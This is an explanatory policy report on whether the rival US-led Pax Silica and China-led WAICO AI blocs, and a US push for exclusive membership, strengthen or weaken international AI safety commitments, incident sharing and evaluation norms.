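# Whether exclusive AI alliance membership helps or harms global safety coordination

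## What are the rival AI blocs, and are states being made to choose between them?

Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) are both AI blocs, meaning groups of states that cooperate on artificial intelligence under the lead of one major power. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 and leads it. China proposed WAICO, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Pax Silica deals mainly with the physical inputs to AI, such as chips, minerals and energy. WAICO covers AI cooperation and governance more broadly, and its founders aim it mainly at developing countries.

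In August 2026 Reuters reported that the US State Department had drafted a letter telling 35 partner governments that they could not belong to both blocs. Such an exclusivity rule, which bars a member of one body from also belonging to a rival, would mostly affect third states, meaning those that both the United States and China are courting. Many of them hedge, keeping ties with both powers so as not to depend on either, and dual membership (belonging to two rival bodies at once) is one way to do this.

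The draft letter concerns technology and supply chains, but a rule like this could also affect AI safety. Governments that want to reduce the dangers of AI need safety commitments from one another, which are promises by states or companies to limit, test for or disclose those dangers. They also need incident sharing, so that they hear when an AI system causes harm or nearly does in another country. And they need evaluation norms, which are shared methods and expectations for testing what AI models can do and how safely they behave. An exclusivity rule might make commitments within a bloc firmer, because a member could no longer turn to the other bloc when a promise became hard to keep. It might also leave the two blocs testing models differently and not hearing about each other's accidents. How much either effect matters depends partly on whether states really have to choose between blocs,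 and on which states do.

### Pax Silica

Seven governments signed the Pax Silica Declaration at its launch: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, lists 25 signatories by August 2026. Bean counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, an article for the think tank ORF America. The difference may depend on whether the EU and Taiwan count as full signatories.

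The Declaration is non-binding, so a government that ignored it would break no treaty. The benefits of signing are mostly commercial. Members get access to shared investment opportunities in AI-related projects, according to the Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. US officials also want them to take part in joint projects and in export controls, which limit sales of sensitive technology abroad. The long-run aim is for members to rely less on adversaries for minerals, chips and AI models.

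Countries seem to join the initiative through Washington. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (The Next Web, 2026) notes that members' names have become public one at a time, as each country joined. Bean thinks the initiative is worth having but reports that critics call it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and find its membership inconsistent, with Canada and Mexico both outside.

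A looser group of governments surrounds this core. On 25 and 26 June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, chaired a second Pax Silica summit in Washington. Governments of 35 "countries and regions" signed a joint statement there, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), in *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"*. American officials call it the AI Opportunity Statement, and the ministry published it as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. Its wording is soft even by diplomatic standards, with phrases such as "express our desire", "aim to champion" and "plan to deepen". Signatories favour regulation that promotes innovation, joint research on energy and minerals, easier flows of venture capital across borders, and wider access to computing power. They will also "explore opportunities"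 to export a shared package of AI technology to partner countries.

The text says nothing about membership of other bodies, which is unsurprising because governments did not sign the WAICO agreement until three weeks later. A government that signed in June therefore did not promise to stay out of a Chinese-led organisation, and could fairly regard a later demand to do so as a new condition.

### WAICO

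Chinese Premier Li Qiang first proposed WAICO at the World AI Conference in July 2025. A year later, Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement for China in Shanghai. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists other signers including Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, a senior official of the Russian presidential office, and the deputy prime ministers of Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

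WAICO is an intergovernmental organisation with a permanent seat in Shanghai, which makes it more formal than Pax Silica. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing from a European project that follows standards policy in China, describes its structure. A Council takes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. Any state can join, and the Council may admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. It may also set up working groups.

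WAICO has three declared priorities. It will help countries build AI capacity through training, policy exchanges, technological cooperation and joint research. It will match countries that have technology to offer with countries that want it, and encourage open-source projects. It will also support the United Nations' work on AI. Its founding aims mention safety in general terms. Training and technology are clearly the attraction for a government with few engineers and little computing power. Ethiopia's Ministry of Innovation and Technology explained its accession in those terms, as a sign of commitment to AI, digital transformation and technology cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026).

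In July, Chinese officials said that joining the World AI Cooperation Organization does not affect a country's cooperation with third parties or place unnecessary constraints on its AI development, according to *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai that draws on state television. This assurance is the opposite of an exclusivity rule, but it comes from unnamed officials through the press, so it carries less weight than a clause in the agreement would. It is consistent with the Chinese government's position paper for a UN meeting that same month, which argued that countries have a right to choose their own path of technological development, as Stanciuc (2026) described in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*.

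WAICO's membership figures include states that have signed its agreement but not ratified it. *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that China's legislators voted to ratify on 6 November 2026. Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun noted that China was the first state to do so, put the number of founding members at 38, and invited more countries to join, according to 曹 and 孙 (2026) in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, another Xinhua report. He also described the organisation as still in preparation. Until early November, every "member" of WAICO was a signatory whose government could still decline to ratify. A state under American pressure could leave the agreement unratified without publicly withdrawing.

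SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the organisation's first 37 signatories, including China, cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. SESEC adds that most of them have limited technological capabilities, and leaves open whether the organisation will produce genuine pluralism or lead countries to adopt Chinese-led standards by default.

### Benefits, penalties and exclusivity

Governments can use membership to influence other states in several ways, which commentary on the two blocs tends not to distinguish. The most familiar is to offer benefits only to members, such as Pax Silica's shared investment opportunities. A state that stays outside misses these benefits but keeps what it already had.

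Outsider penalties are harsher because they leave a country that stays out worse off than before. Members impose a penalty, such as a tariff or a trade ban, on states that have not joined. For example, the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, bars its parties from trading the chemicals it controls with states outside the treaty.

An exclusivity rule restricts which other groups a member can belong to. The State Department's draft letter contains one, under which a government could meet every other obligation of Pax Silica membership and still have to leave if it belonged to a competing initiative. Benefits and penalties matter because they determine how much a state loses by breaking the rule.

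For now, the threat behind the draft letter is that officials would exclude an offending state from Pax Silica, and the state would lose the investment access that comes with membership. The rule therefore puts the most pressure on governments that most value that access, and hardly any on a state like Cuba or Belarus that has no prospect of receiving it.

China's position is different because much of what it offers is hard to withhold. Its companies release many of their models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. The Next Web reported in August that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, by the estimate of the site's chief executive. A government can use these models without joining WAICO and would keep them if it left. China would therefore have little leverage to enforce an exclusivity rule of its own, which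 may be one reason Chinese officials promise not to have one. The difference could narrow if China limits overseas access to some of its leading models, a step the Reuters report also said the government was weighing.

### The State Department's draft letter

On 14 August 2026, Michael Martina of Reuters broke the story of a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, citing an internal draft and an interview with a US official. The letter does not mention China or open a negotiation. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the drafters wrote, and they urged governments to "choose deliberately". They described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment, more than a subscription, that cannot be combined with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

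Kazakhstan appears to have prompted the letter. In June the US government celebrated Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of the critical minerals needed for advanced technology, as the first Central Asian country to join Pax Silica. In July Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement. Reuters could identify no other country that had joined both, and reported alarm in Washington. Minerals explain much of the alarm. China has near-monopolies over several of them and has used them as leverage in its tariff dispute with the United States, so American officials wanted a loyal supplier.

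The official who spoke anonymously to Reuters said "you can't have it both ways", arguing that a country cannot credibly be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while it signs up to a Chinese initiative that advances a competing vision. That argument has some force where members share sensitive technology, but less where they share investment opportunities or a general statement of purpose. The State Department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". China's embassy in Washington replied that politicising trade and technology would "stifle global AI advances and serve no one's interests".

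The draft would be awkward to apply, partly because its addressees do not match its rule. The rule is tied to the Pax Silica Declaration, but the letter would go to all 35 signatories of the looser statement, roughly ten of which had not signed the Declaration. Those governments' only link to the bloc was symbolic, so it is unclear what they would have to give up or what they would lose by refusing.

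The phrase about conflicting expectations is vague. On the Chinese account, WAICO places no constraints on its members' dealings with others, so Kazakhstan could answer that membership creates no conflicting expectations. The State Department would presumably reply that it decides what counts as a conflict, and the vagueness lets it tolerate a useful partner and punish a less useful one. Third states would then find it hard to know in advance which memberships are safe.

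The last difficulty is that the foreign ministry that wrote the draft, according to Reuters, may lack the authority to impose the condition on other governments. Reuters reported no sign that Japan, the United Kingdom or any other member had agreed to it, and a non-binding declaration has no procedure for expelling members. The United States could still enforce the condition informally by influencing who is invited to summits and who takes part in which projects.

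It is unclear whether the State Department sent the letter. Reuters could not determine when officials meant to send it or whether they might amend it first, and the draft had no date. A commentary in the Chinese business outlet Caixin is written as though Singapore had already received the letter, but no official in Washington or Singapore has confirmed that on the record. The commentary mentions the letter only in passing, so it is weak evidence against Reuters' first-hand description of an unsent draft. The safest reading is that the US was preparing an exclusivity rule in August 2026 and that the rule's status since then is unknown. Governments may still have learned most of the letter's message from press coverage of the leaked draft.

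The draft drew criticism at once. Rui Ma, an analyst of Chinese technology, argued on X that the letter might do the United States more harm than good. As The Next Web summarised Ma's argument, other countries were watching one side turn supply chains into a weapon while the other promoted open technology, and alliances shift as incentives change. Several software developers argued instead that countries should build their own systems and depend on neither bloc, though few third states could afford to.

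### Who belongs to both

Claims of dual membership are harder to check because the American side has been less forthcoming with names. SESEC lists 37 WAICO signatories: 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). Pax Silica's members have to be identified from announcements and press reports. They include the seven founders, along with India, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Taiwan, the EU and Kazakhstan, the last two of which appear in The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026).

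Kazakhstan is the only named participant in Pax Silica that also appears on SESEC's WAICO list. The Chinese Foreign Ministry identified Deputy Prime Minister Zhaslan Madiyev as the official who signed the WAICO agreement for Kazakhstan.

That result holds for the Declaration but may not hold for the AI Opportunity Statement. The Next Web pointed out in August that the 35 names were still not public, so a government could have signed both the June statement and the July agreement without outsiders knowing. Such a government would also receive the draft letter. One WAICO signatory could not be checked either, because SESEC lists only 37 and the Chinese count is 38.

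| State or group | Pax Silica | WAICO agreement | San Francisco Declaration (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Joined June 2026 | Signed 16 July 2026 | No |
| Singapore | Founder | No | Yes |
| India | Yes | No | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates, Qatar | Yes | No | Yes |
| Indonesia, Malaysia | No | Signed 16 July 2026 | No |
| Vietnam, Brunei | No | Signed 31 July 2026 | No |
| European Union | Yes | No member state has signed | No |

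### How third states have responded

WAICO grew quickly at first. Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania followed on 31 July, according to Qianlong's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). A ninth newcomer brought the total to 38 by mid-August. Stanciuc, citing the South China Morning Post, presented this growth as happening while US officials were telling countries to choose.

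The dates do not support reading the growth as defiance. Eight of the nine newcomers signed two weeks before Reuters published anything about the letter. After publication the official count stopped growing, and Guo still gave it as 38 in November. The count alone cannot show whether the leak deterred some governments, or whether the willing ones had already signed and others were waiting to see the organisation working before they committed.

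Kazakhstan has said little in public, and its embassy in Washington did not respond to Reuters. Its choice looks less odd given its location. It borders both Russia and China, and Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan signed the WAICO agreement on the same day, leaving Turkmenistan as the only Central Asian state that stayed out. Refusing would have set Kazakhstan apart from most of its neighbours, and signing had no downside under WAICO's rules. The Chinese total was unchanged in November, which gives no sign that Kazakhstan has since withdrawn.

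Singapore is on the American side of the table above. It founded Pax Silica with six others and has not signed the WAICO agreement. If it did receive the letter, as the Caixin commentary implies, it had no WAICO membership to give up. The rule would still have taken away its option of joining WAICO later, or of using its good relations with both powers to take part in both blocs, as it would for other governments in this position.

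The rest of Southeast Asia went largely the other way. Seven of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) have signed the WAICO agreement: Laos, Cambodia, Myanmar, Indonesia, Malaysia, Vietnam and Brunei. Indonesia sent a coordinating minister to the July event, whereas a chargé d'affaires, the diplomat who stands in for an ambassador, signed for Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Vietnam's choice of a lower-ranking signatory may reflect caution, or only who was in Beijing that week.

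In the Philippines, which has not signed, the controversy is over the American project. Tens of thousands of people protested against Pax Silica and a planned technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026). Siding with one bloc has drawbacks at home as well as abroad, and they may affect people with no interest in the rivalry.

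India joined Pax Silica and is not on the WAICO list, although it often works with China, Russia and Brazil in other forums such as BRICS, the club of large emerging economies. The United Arab Emirates made the same choice. At the June summit, Helberg singled out a bilateral AI Acceleration Partnership with the Emirates and promised to reaffirm how much Washington valued the relationship. Neighbouring Oman signed with China. A strictly applied exclusivity rule would therefore divide BRICS, ASEAN and the Gulf states, whose members are used to working together across such lines.

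The United Kingdom is a founding member of Pax Silica, and both Bean and The National include the EU among the participants. This partly answers The Next Web's worry in August, when it noticed that Reuters had named no European country among the members and wondered whether any European capital would receive the letter. The Next Web argued more convincingly that the EU has been building a third position, with local-content rules for hardware and investment in European computing, satellites and models. No EU member state has signed the WAICO agreement, so the EU would have to change little to comply with the rule.

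An exclusive-membership rule would require little of almost any government now. Most already belong to one bloc or neither without having been ordered to choose, and according to the public record only Kazakhstan would have to leave one. The rule would have a larger effect on governments still outside WAICO that might want to join later.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten members of Pax Silica signed a further document, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories listed in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) were the seven founders (the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom) and India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

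The signatories agreed to work together to protect critical technology supply chains, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). They will set up joint working groups on protecting technology and infrastructure. *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), from the trade news site Radar Digital, reports that there are five groups and no immediate trade restrictions. A central aim is to stop the unauthorised transfer or leakage of sensitive know-how, from hardware and software to energy, communications and data, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026). Israeli officials spoke of "Collaborative Sovereignty", the idea that countries protect their own technology better by pooling their efforts.

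In practice, Pax Silica appears to have an inner tier. Thirty-five governments have signed a statement of shared outlook, about 25 have signed the founding Declaration, and ten have agreed to cooperate on protecting technology. Each smaller group has accepted more commitments. Critics in China have focused on this structure. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories "an exclusive small circle" and accuses them of blockading the AI supply chain. However, there is no public indication that the ten have closed their group to other Pax Silica members, and a tier that anyone may join by accepting its duties differs from a club with fixed membership.

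Israel National News' summary of the terms covers the working groups, technology leakage and supply chain diversification, but not dual membership. A new declaration among its closest partners would have been an obvious place for the State Department to turn its August draft into a common rule, but there is no sign that it did so. The duty to prevent leakage could indirectly have a similar effect. WAICO's first priority includes technological cooperation and joint research, and a government that had promised nine partners to guard sensitive know-how would need to keep much of its AI work out of such projects, so it could be a member of WAICO with little to contribute.

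None of the ten appears on SESEC's list of WAICO signatories. Kazakhstan, which signed with China, is not one of the ten, but neither are some fifteen other Pax Silica participants, including the EU. Its absence is therefore poor evidence that it was punished for signing, or that anyone has yet enforced a choice between the blocs.

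## What do the two blocs promise on AI safety?

An exclusivity rule can make a bloc's safety commitments firmer only if the bloc has some, and Pax Silica has almost none. Its members have promised to protect AI technology from theft and to rely on suppliers they trust, but there is no public evidence that they have promised to test models for dangerous behaviour or to report accidents. WAICO's founders name safety as an aim, and the Chinese government has backed fuller recommendations on testing and shared warnings, but governments would face no consequence for ignoring them.

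The word "security" in these texts is easy to misread as safety, but a perfectly guarded model could still be dangerous. Technology security means protecting chips, designs and software from thieves, spies and hostile governments. AI safety concerns what a system does, even when its rightful owner is running it, including whether it will help a user make a weapon or break into computers that nobody told it to touch.

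Security and safety promises overlap on protecting a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output. Someone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards and run the model anywhere, and the developer cannot take it back. A promise to prevent theft therefore supports promises about safety, but it gives other governments no information about how the model behaves.

### The Pax Silica texts

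NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces the Declaration of December 2025 in full. The Declaration's only possible reference to the safety of AI systems is a statement that "trustworthy systems are essential to safeguarding our mutual security and prosperity". The drafters did not define "trustworthy", but elsewhere they wrote of trusted partners, vendors and networks, so they probably meant systems from friendly suppliers more than systems that have passed a test.

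The clauses on security are more concrete. Signatories "understand the importance" of coordinating how they enforce their own policies against undue access to sensitive technology. They also "seek" to build only information networks free from the control of countries or entities of concern. But these verbs are too weak to create a duty, and the Declaration sets up no body to check what governments do and no procedure for dealing with one that falls short.

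The Lithuanian government's version of the *Pax Silica Declaration* is softer than an earlier one. It omits the phrase "countries or entities of concern", a tribute to President Trump and a reference to the practices of "third countries", and its signatories want to reduce "excessive" rather than "coercive" dependencies. It is unclear which governments signed which version. The difference matters because the State Department's draft letter treated the Declaration as a commitment that conflicts with joining a rival initiative. Governments that signed the earlier version at least agreed to keep some of their networks out of the hands of unnamed adversaries, but those that signed the softer one could fairly question whether there is a conflict.

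The June 2026 statement on AI opportunity moves further from safety. The text on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs mentions testing once, as something that startups, workers and others should be able to do in a "pro-growth regulatory environment". The signatories want AI to be "secure and trusted", but again give no standard for judging it. *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, reports that the State Department published the full list of signatories in June, which contradicts The Next Web's remark in August that the names were not public.

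Jacob Helberg of the State Department has been open about this emphasis. "Governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction," he told the June summit, according to *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS. New India Abroad quotes him as believing in "AI opportunity, not AI trepidation" and promising to resist burdensome regulations that reach across borders. His remarks do not bind other members, but they do show what the lead government wants from the bloc.

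The ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration in November went into more detail, nearly all of it about security. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes two categories of assets that the signatories want to protect. One, sensitive technologies, includes goods, software, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities that would give a military, intelligence or economic advantage to a hostile actor who obtained them.

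Critical infrastructure, the second category, includes ports, energy networks, communications and digital platforms. The signatories worry about hostile control of these systems, but also about their "disruption" and "degradation". A malfunctioning AI agent could cause either, so such an accident in a port or power grid might fall within the Declaration. This clause probably leaves the most room for AI safety, although there is no sign that the drafters intended this.

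The signatories proposed five working groups. Four will deal with pro-innovation policy; adoption of AI across the economy; supply chains; and "safe harbours" and security hubs. The fifth, on "SI security and resilience", sounds closest to safety. (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the State Department's preferred term.) Its remit is vague enough that news outlets describe it differently. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) uses the phrase "technology security and resilience", while Radar Digital refers to the resilience of technological infrastructure. Neither description mentions testing models.

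None of this is legally binding. Radar Digital describes the declaration as political cooperation, with participants to decide on specific measures later. Bureaucracy Times, an outlet that covers US federal agencies, says the declaration leaves open how governments will carry it out and how Congress and the public can judge the results. A Senate committee has called for a State Department strategy that covers Pax Silica, but the request is in explanatory material and is not an enacted reporting requirement.

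The only monitoring the American government has planned is of cargo. In August the State Department invited bids to build a system, starting in Panama, that would verify shipments cryptographically and use AI to decide which ones customs officers should inspect. The department described a commitment of up to $50 million. Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won the contract by mid-November. The system would not reveal how a model behaves, but if it works, it could help show where advanced chips end up, which would be useful to anyone who later wanted to enforce rules on large AI projects.

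### WAICO and the Chinese action plan

WAICO's founding agreement is a treaty, so unlike the Pax Silica texts, it can bind the states that ratify it. Its safety obligations, however, appear to be slight. The official summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives the organisation's purpose as steering AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a regional communications body whose members include Russia and Kazakhstan, lists promoting "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" AI as one of three objectives. Neither document mentions a duty on members to test models or disclose incidents, a body to monitor compliance, or a penalty. Treaties often contain more than their summaries, but governments rarely leave a strong new obligation out of the announcement.

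The RCC lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's functions, and this function could matter more than the objectives. Standards can cover how engineers test a model for dangerous abilities as well as whether products work together. But the RCC puts this function next to interoperability and open-source software, which suggests that compatibility is the main concern.

China's more detailed proposals are in Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which the World AI Conference issued on the day that Li Qiang proposed WAICO. The plan calls for timely risk assessment, a testing and evaluation system, sharing of threat information, and emergency response mechanisms. On paper, this comes much closer to incident sharing and evaluation norms than anything in the Pax Silica texts. But no state signed the plan, and it gives nobody the job of checking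 whether governments follow it. WAICO's members could adopt these proposals as their programme, but joining the organisation does not by itself commit a government to them.

The Chinese texts are also ambiguous about whether they mean safety or security. In a paper for a UN commission, China (2025) restated its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which asks states to give equal weight to development and *anquan*, a word that means both. The initiative's opening paragraph mentions unpredictable risks from AI, which suggests safety, but the sentence that asks for equal weight uses the standard vocabulary of Chinese security policy.

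| Text | Wording on safety or security | Legal force | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration (December 2025) | "Trustworthy systems"; protecting technology from outside access | Political statement | Nobody | No procedure |
| AI opportunity statement (June 2026) | "Secure and trusted" AI; pro-growth regulation | Political statement | Nobody | No procedure |
| San Francisco Declaration (November 2026) | Protection from theft and disruption; a working group on security and resilience | Political statement | Still open | No announced penalty |
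| WAICO agreement (July 2026) | Aim of "beneficial, safe and fair" AI | Treaty, for states that ratify | Official summary names nobody | Official summary gives no penalty |
| Chinese action plan (July 2025) | Risk testing, threat information, emergency response | Recommendation | Nobody | No procedure |

### Safety promises outside both blocs

Some governments made firmer promises than these in the same month as the San Francisco signing. On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). They committed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. The risks they named include loss of control over AI. They also committed to share information on incidents, and the developers among them, including OpenAI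 and Anthropic, promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control.

The Paris text is also a declaration, with no penalties, and on incidents its signatories agreed only to explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. But it is far more specific about safety than either bloc's texts. Neither the United States nor China signed it. Japan and the United Kingdom did, and six days later both signed the San Francisco Declaration, so membership of the American bloc has not kept them from making safety commitments elsewhere. Nobody appears to have objected that the Paris pledge to comply with "rigorous safety standards" conflicts with Helberg's dislike of burdensome regulation, though a strict reader in Washington might.

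### What a comparison of fifteen instruments found

Do groups that are choosy about their members tend to care more about safety? Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, offer some evidence. They coded fifteen international AI governance instruments and institutions from public documents. For each one they recorded who may join, and they scored how much emphasis it places on various principles, giving each principle 0, 0.5 or 1. They then combined five of the scores into an index:

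orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A negative score means that an instrument leans towards rights and safety, and a positive score that it leans towards sovereignty and development.

| Instrument or institution | Who may join | Orientation |
|---|---|---|
| WAICO (as proposed) | Any state | +2.0 |
| BRICS statement on AI governance | Club | +2.0 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative | Any state | +1.5 |
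| African Union AI strategy | Regional | +1.5 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Any state | +1.0 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | Any state | 0.0 |
| ASEAN guide | Regional | 0.0 |
| Seoul summit declaration | Club | −0.5 |
| Bletchley summit declaration | Club | −1.0 |
| Global Partnership on AI | Shared values | −1.0 |
| OECD AI principles | Capability | −1.0 |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | Shared values | −1.0 |
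| G7 Hiroshima process | Shared values | −1.5 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Shared values | −1.5 |
| EU AI Act | Regional | −2.0 |

The four bodies that screen members by shared values all have negative scores, while the four that admit any state score zero or above. Guey and colleagues conclude that there are two models of an AI institution: a community of like-minded states that accepts a small membership to stay cohesive, and a broad coalition that accepts thin common principles to extend its reach. WAICO belongs to the second, and Guey and colleagues say no existing multilateral body offers its combination of open membership, no values test and a focus on development.

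The pattern is about shared values rather than exclusion, though it could encourage a supporter of exclusivity. The BRICS statement comes from a closed club and has the same score as WAICO. The EU AI Act, which has the lowest score, applies a regional test. Because all the values-screened bodies are Western-led, it is also unclear from the data whether screening produces an interest in safety or whether the governments that screen were already interested in it.

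The index is also a poor measure of safety alone, because it combines safety with rights and sets both against three other principles. An instrument that fully emphasized all five would score +1 and appear to lean away from safety. WAICO's +2.0 is compatible with either no emphasis on safety or the maximum, depending on its other scores.

Guey and colleagues finished their draft in June 2026, before any state had signed the WAICO agreement, so they coded the organisation from its stated intentions. It scored one out of five for how much of its institutional structure was in place, level with the lowest of the other cases. It now has a defined membership and a planned secretariat, and would score higher. Four of the five named researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, but that is no reason to dismiss the results, which include WAICO's low score, and they have released their data.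 However, the scores depend on judgement, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether independent coders would agree.

The biggest gap for this question is that the fifteen cases do not include Pax Silica, which would fit the pattern badly. It is a Western-led club that makes trust a condition of membership, yet it says little about the dangers of AI systems. The June statement lists its members' shared values as "entrepreneurship, innovation, and the rule of law". A coder who applied the scheme to the founding Declaration could award almost nothing for rights, and perhaps half a point for safety for the phrase "trustworthy systems".

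### Could a supply-chain bloc take on safety duties later?

Defenders of Pax Silica can reply that it is only a year old and that safety duties could come later. Few international bodies can do much to a member that breaks a promise about AI testing, but Pax Silica's members could, because they control goods that other governments badly want. The founding Declaration covers advanced chips and "frontier foundation models", and its signatories say they will try to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. They could make that access depend on testing a model before release, or on reporting serious incidents. Officials could draft the terms in the working group on security and resilience.

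Some members would probably welcome this. Japan and the United Kingdom accepted similar commitments in Paris. The European Union, which joined on 25 June according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), already has binding AI legislation.

The reply is right about the leverage, but leverage only helps safety if the governments that hold it want to use it that way. The United States leads the bloc, and its officials have presented Pax Silica as an alternative to restriction. Helberg calls it "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy", but enforcing safety duties takes some bureaucracy, since somebody has to collect reports and decide when a government has broken its word. In the August draft letter, American officials proposed using the threat of lost access to secure loyalty, and they didn't mention how partners test or run their models.

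The leverage also works best on countries that import American chips, but American companies build the bloc's strongest models. Washington could press an importing country to accept safety rules for its data centres, which would have some value, since powerful models will run there. But the United States is unlikely to cut off its own developers for breaking an international promise. Other members have some leverage over it, because American chip designers depend on factories in Taiwan and on Japanese materials, though there is no sign that Taiwan or Japan would risk that trade over how a Californian company tests its models.

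WAICO, by contrast, has a treaty, a Council that can take decisions and the power to set up working groups, so its members could adopt testing duties through ordinary procedures. But it has little to withhold from a government that ignored those duties, and most of its members do not build frontier models anyway. The testing rules that would matter most to outsiders are China's own, and no other member is in a good position to press China to keep them.

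## How could an exclusivity rule strengthen commitments?

Neither bloc requires much of its members on safety yet, so the case for exclusivity is mostly about commitments a bloc could make later. Supporters can argue that governments would promise more, and keep their promises more often, in a group whose members belong to no rival bloc. Giving up membership in the rival bloc would show that a government is serious. Members could share more once their secrets were safe from the rival, and they would avoid conflicting obligations. A small group of similar states could also agree on stricter rules than a larger group would.

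### A costly choice shows who is serious

Any government can say that it cares about AI safety, and signing a non-binding text requires almost no sacrifice. Economists use the term "costly signal" for an action that shows commitment because a less committed party would have to give up too much to take it. Leaving or refusing to join a rival bloc could be such a signal. If a government turned down Chinese training and technology to stay in an American-led group, the other members would learn that it valued the group, and they might trust it with more. The State Department's drafters had something like this in mind when they contrasted a commitment with a subscription.

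How much the signal reveals depends on what the government gives up. The United Kingdom was never a likely member of WAICO, so it would give up nothing by promising to stay out, and the other members would learn nothing new. Kazakhstan would give up much more. According to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* (2026), a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, the country needs technology from both the United States and China and wants a say in the rules. A government with those motives might refuse to choose, or might choose China, and still be careful with AI. An exclusivity rule would mainly test how well a state can manage without China, which is only loosely related to how safely it would run a powerful model.

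### Members share more when secrets are safe

Safety work produces information that can be dangerous if misused. To test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers need questions and methods that might also help a weapon-maker. A detailed account of how an AI agent broke into a network could teach others to do the same before the owner has fixed the flaw. If one member of a group also does joint research with a rival, the other members may share less with the whole group, because a single leak would expose the information. Excluding that member could let the others share more.

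American officials make this argument about technology more than about safety. Helberg made it in a January 2026 talk, published as Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). He said that selling AI abroad wins market share but also spreads the technology, some of which may reach buyers Washington distrusts. He wanted members to agree on what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, and did not want to learn from a headline that a foreign military now owned a partner's biggest port.

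That example shows why membership is a poor guide to leaks. A government could sell its port to a Chinese company without joining WAICO, or join and still keep its laboratories closed. In January, Helberg himself seemed to favour checking what partners do. He was wary of a "purity test" for countries that had done business with both sides, saying that anyone who applied one "would quickly run out of friends". He preferred to "trust but verify", with strict standards and specific safeguards. A journalist then asked whether mineral-rich states on good terms with China, including Kazakhstan, Vietnam and Indonesia, were too uncommitted to join. "Probably not," Helberg replied, because minerals are much less sensitive than chipmaking and a country that wants to compete must "meet people where they are".

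Seven months later, Reuters found that Helberg's department had drafted a letter with a blanket condition. Other officials may have written it, so the letter does not prove that he changed his mind. But his reasoning in January better fits a narrower rule that sets tougher conditions only for governments that receive the most sensitive material.

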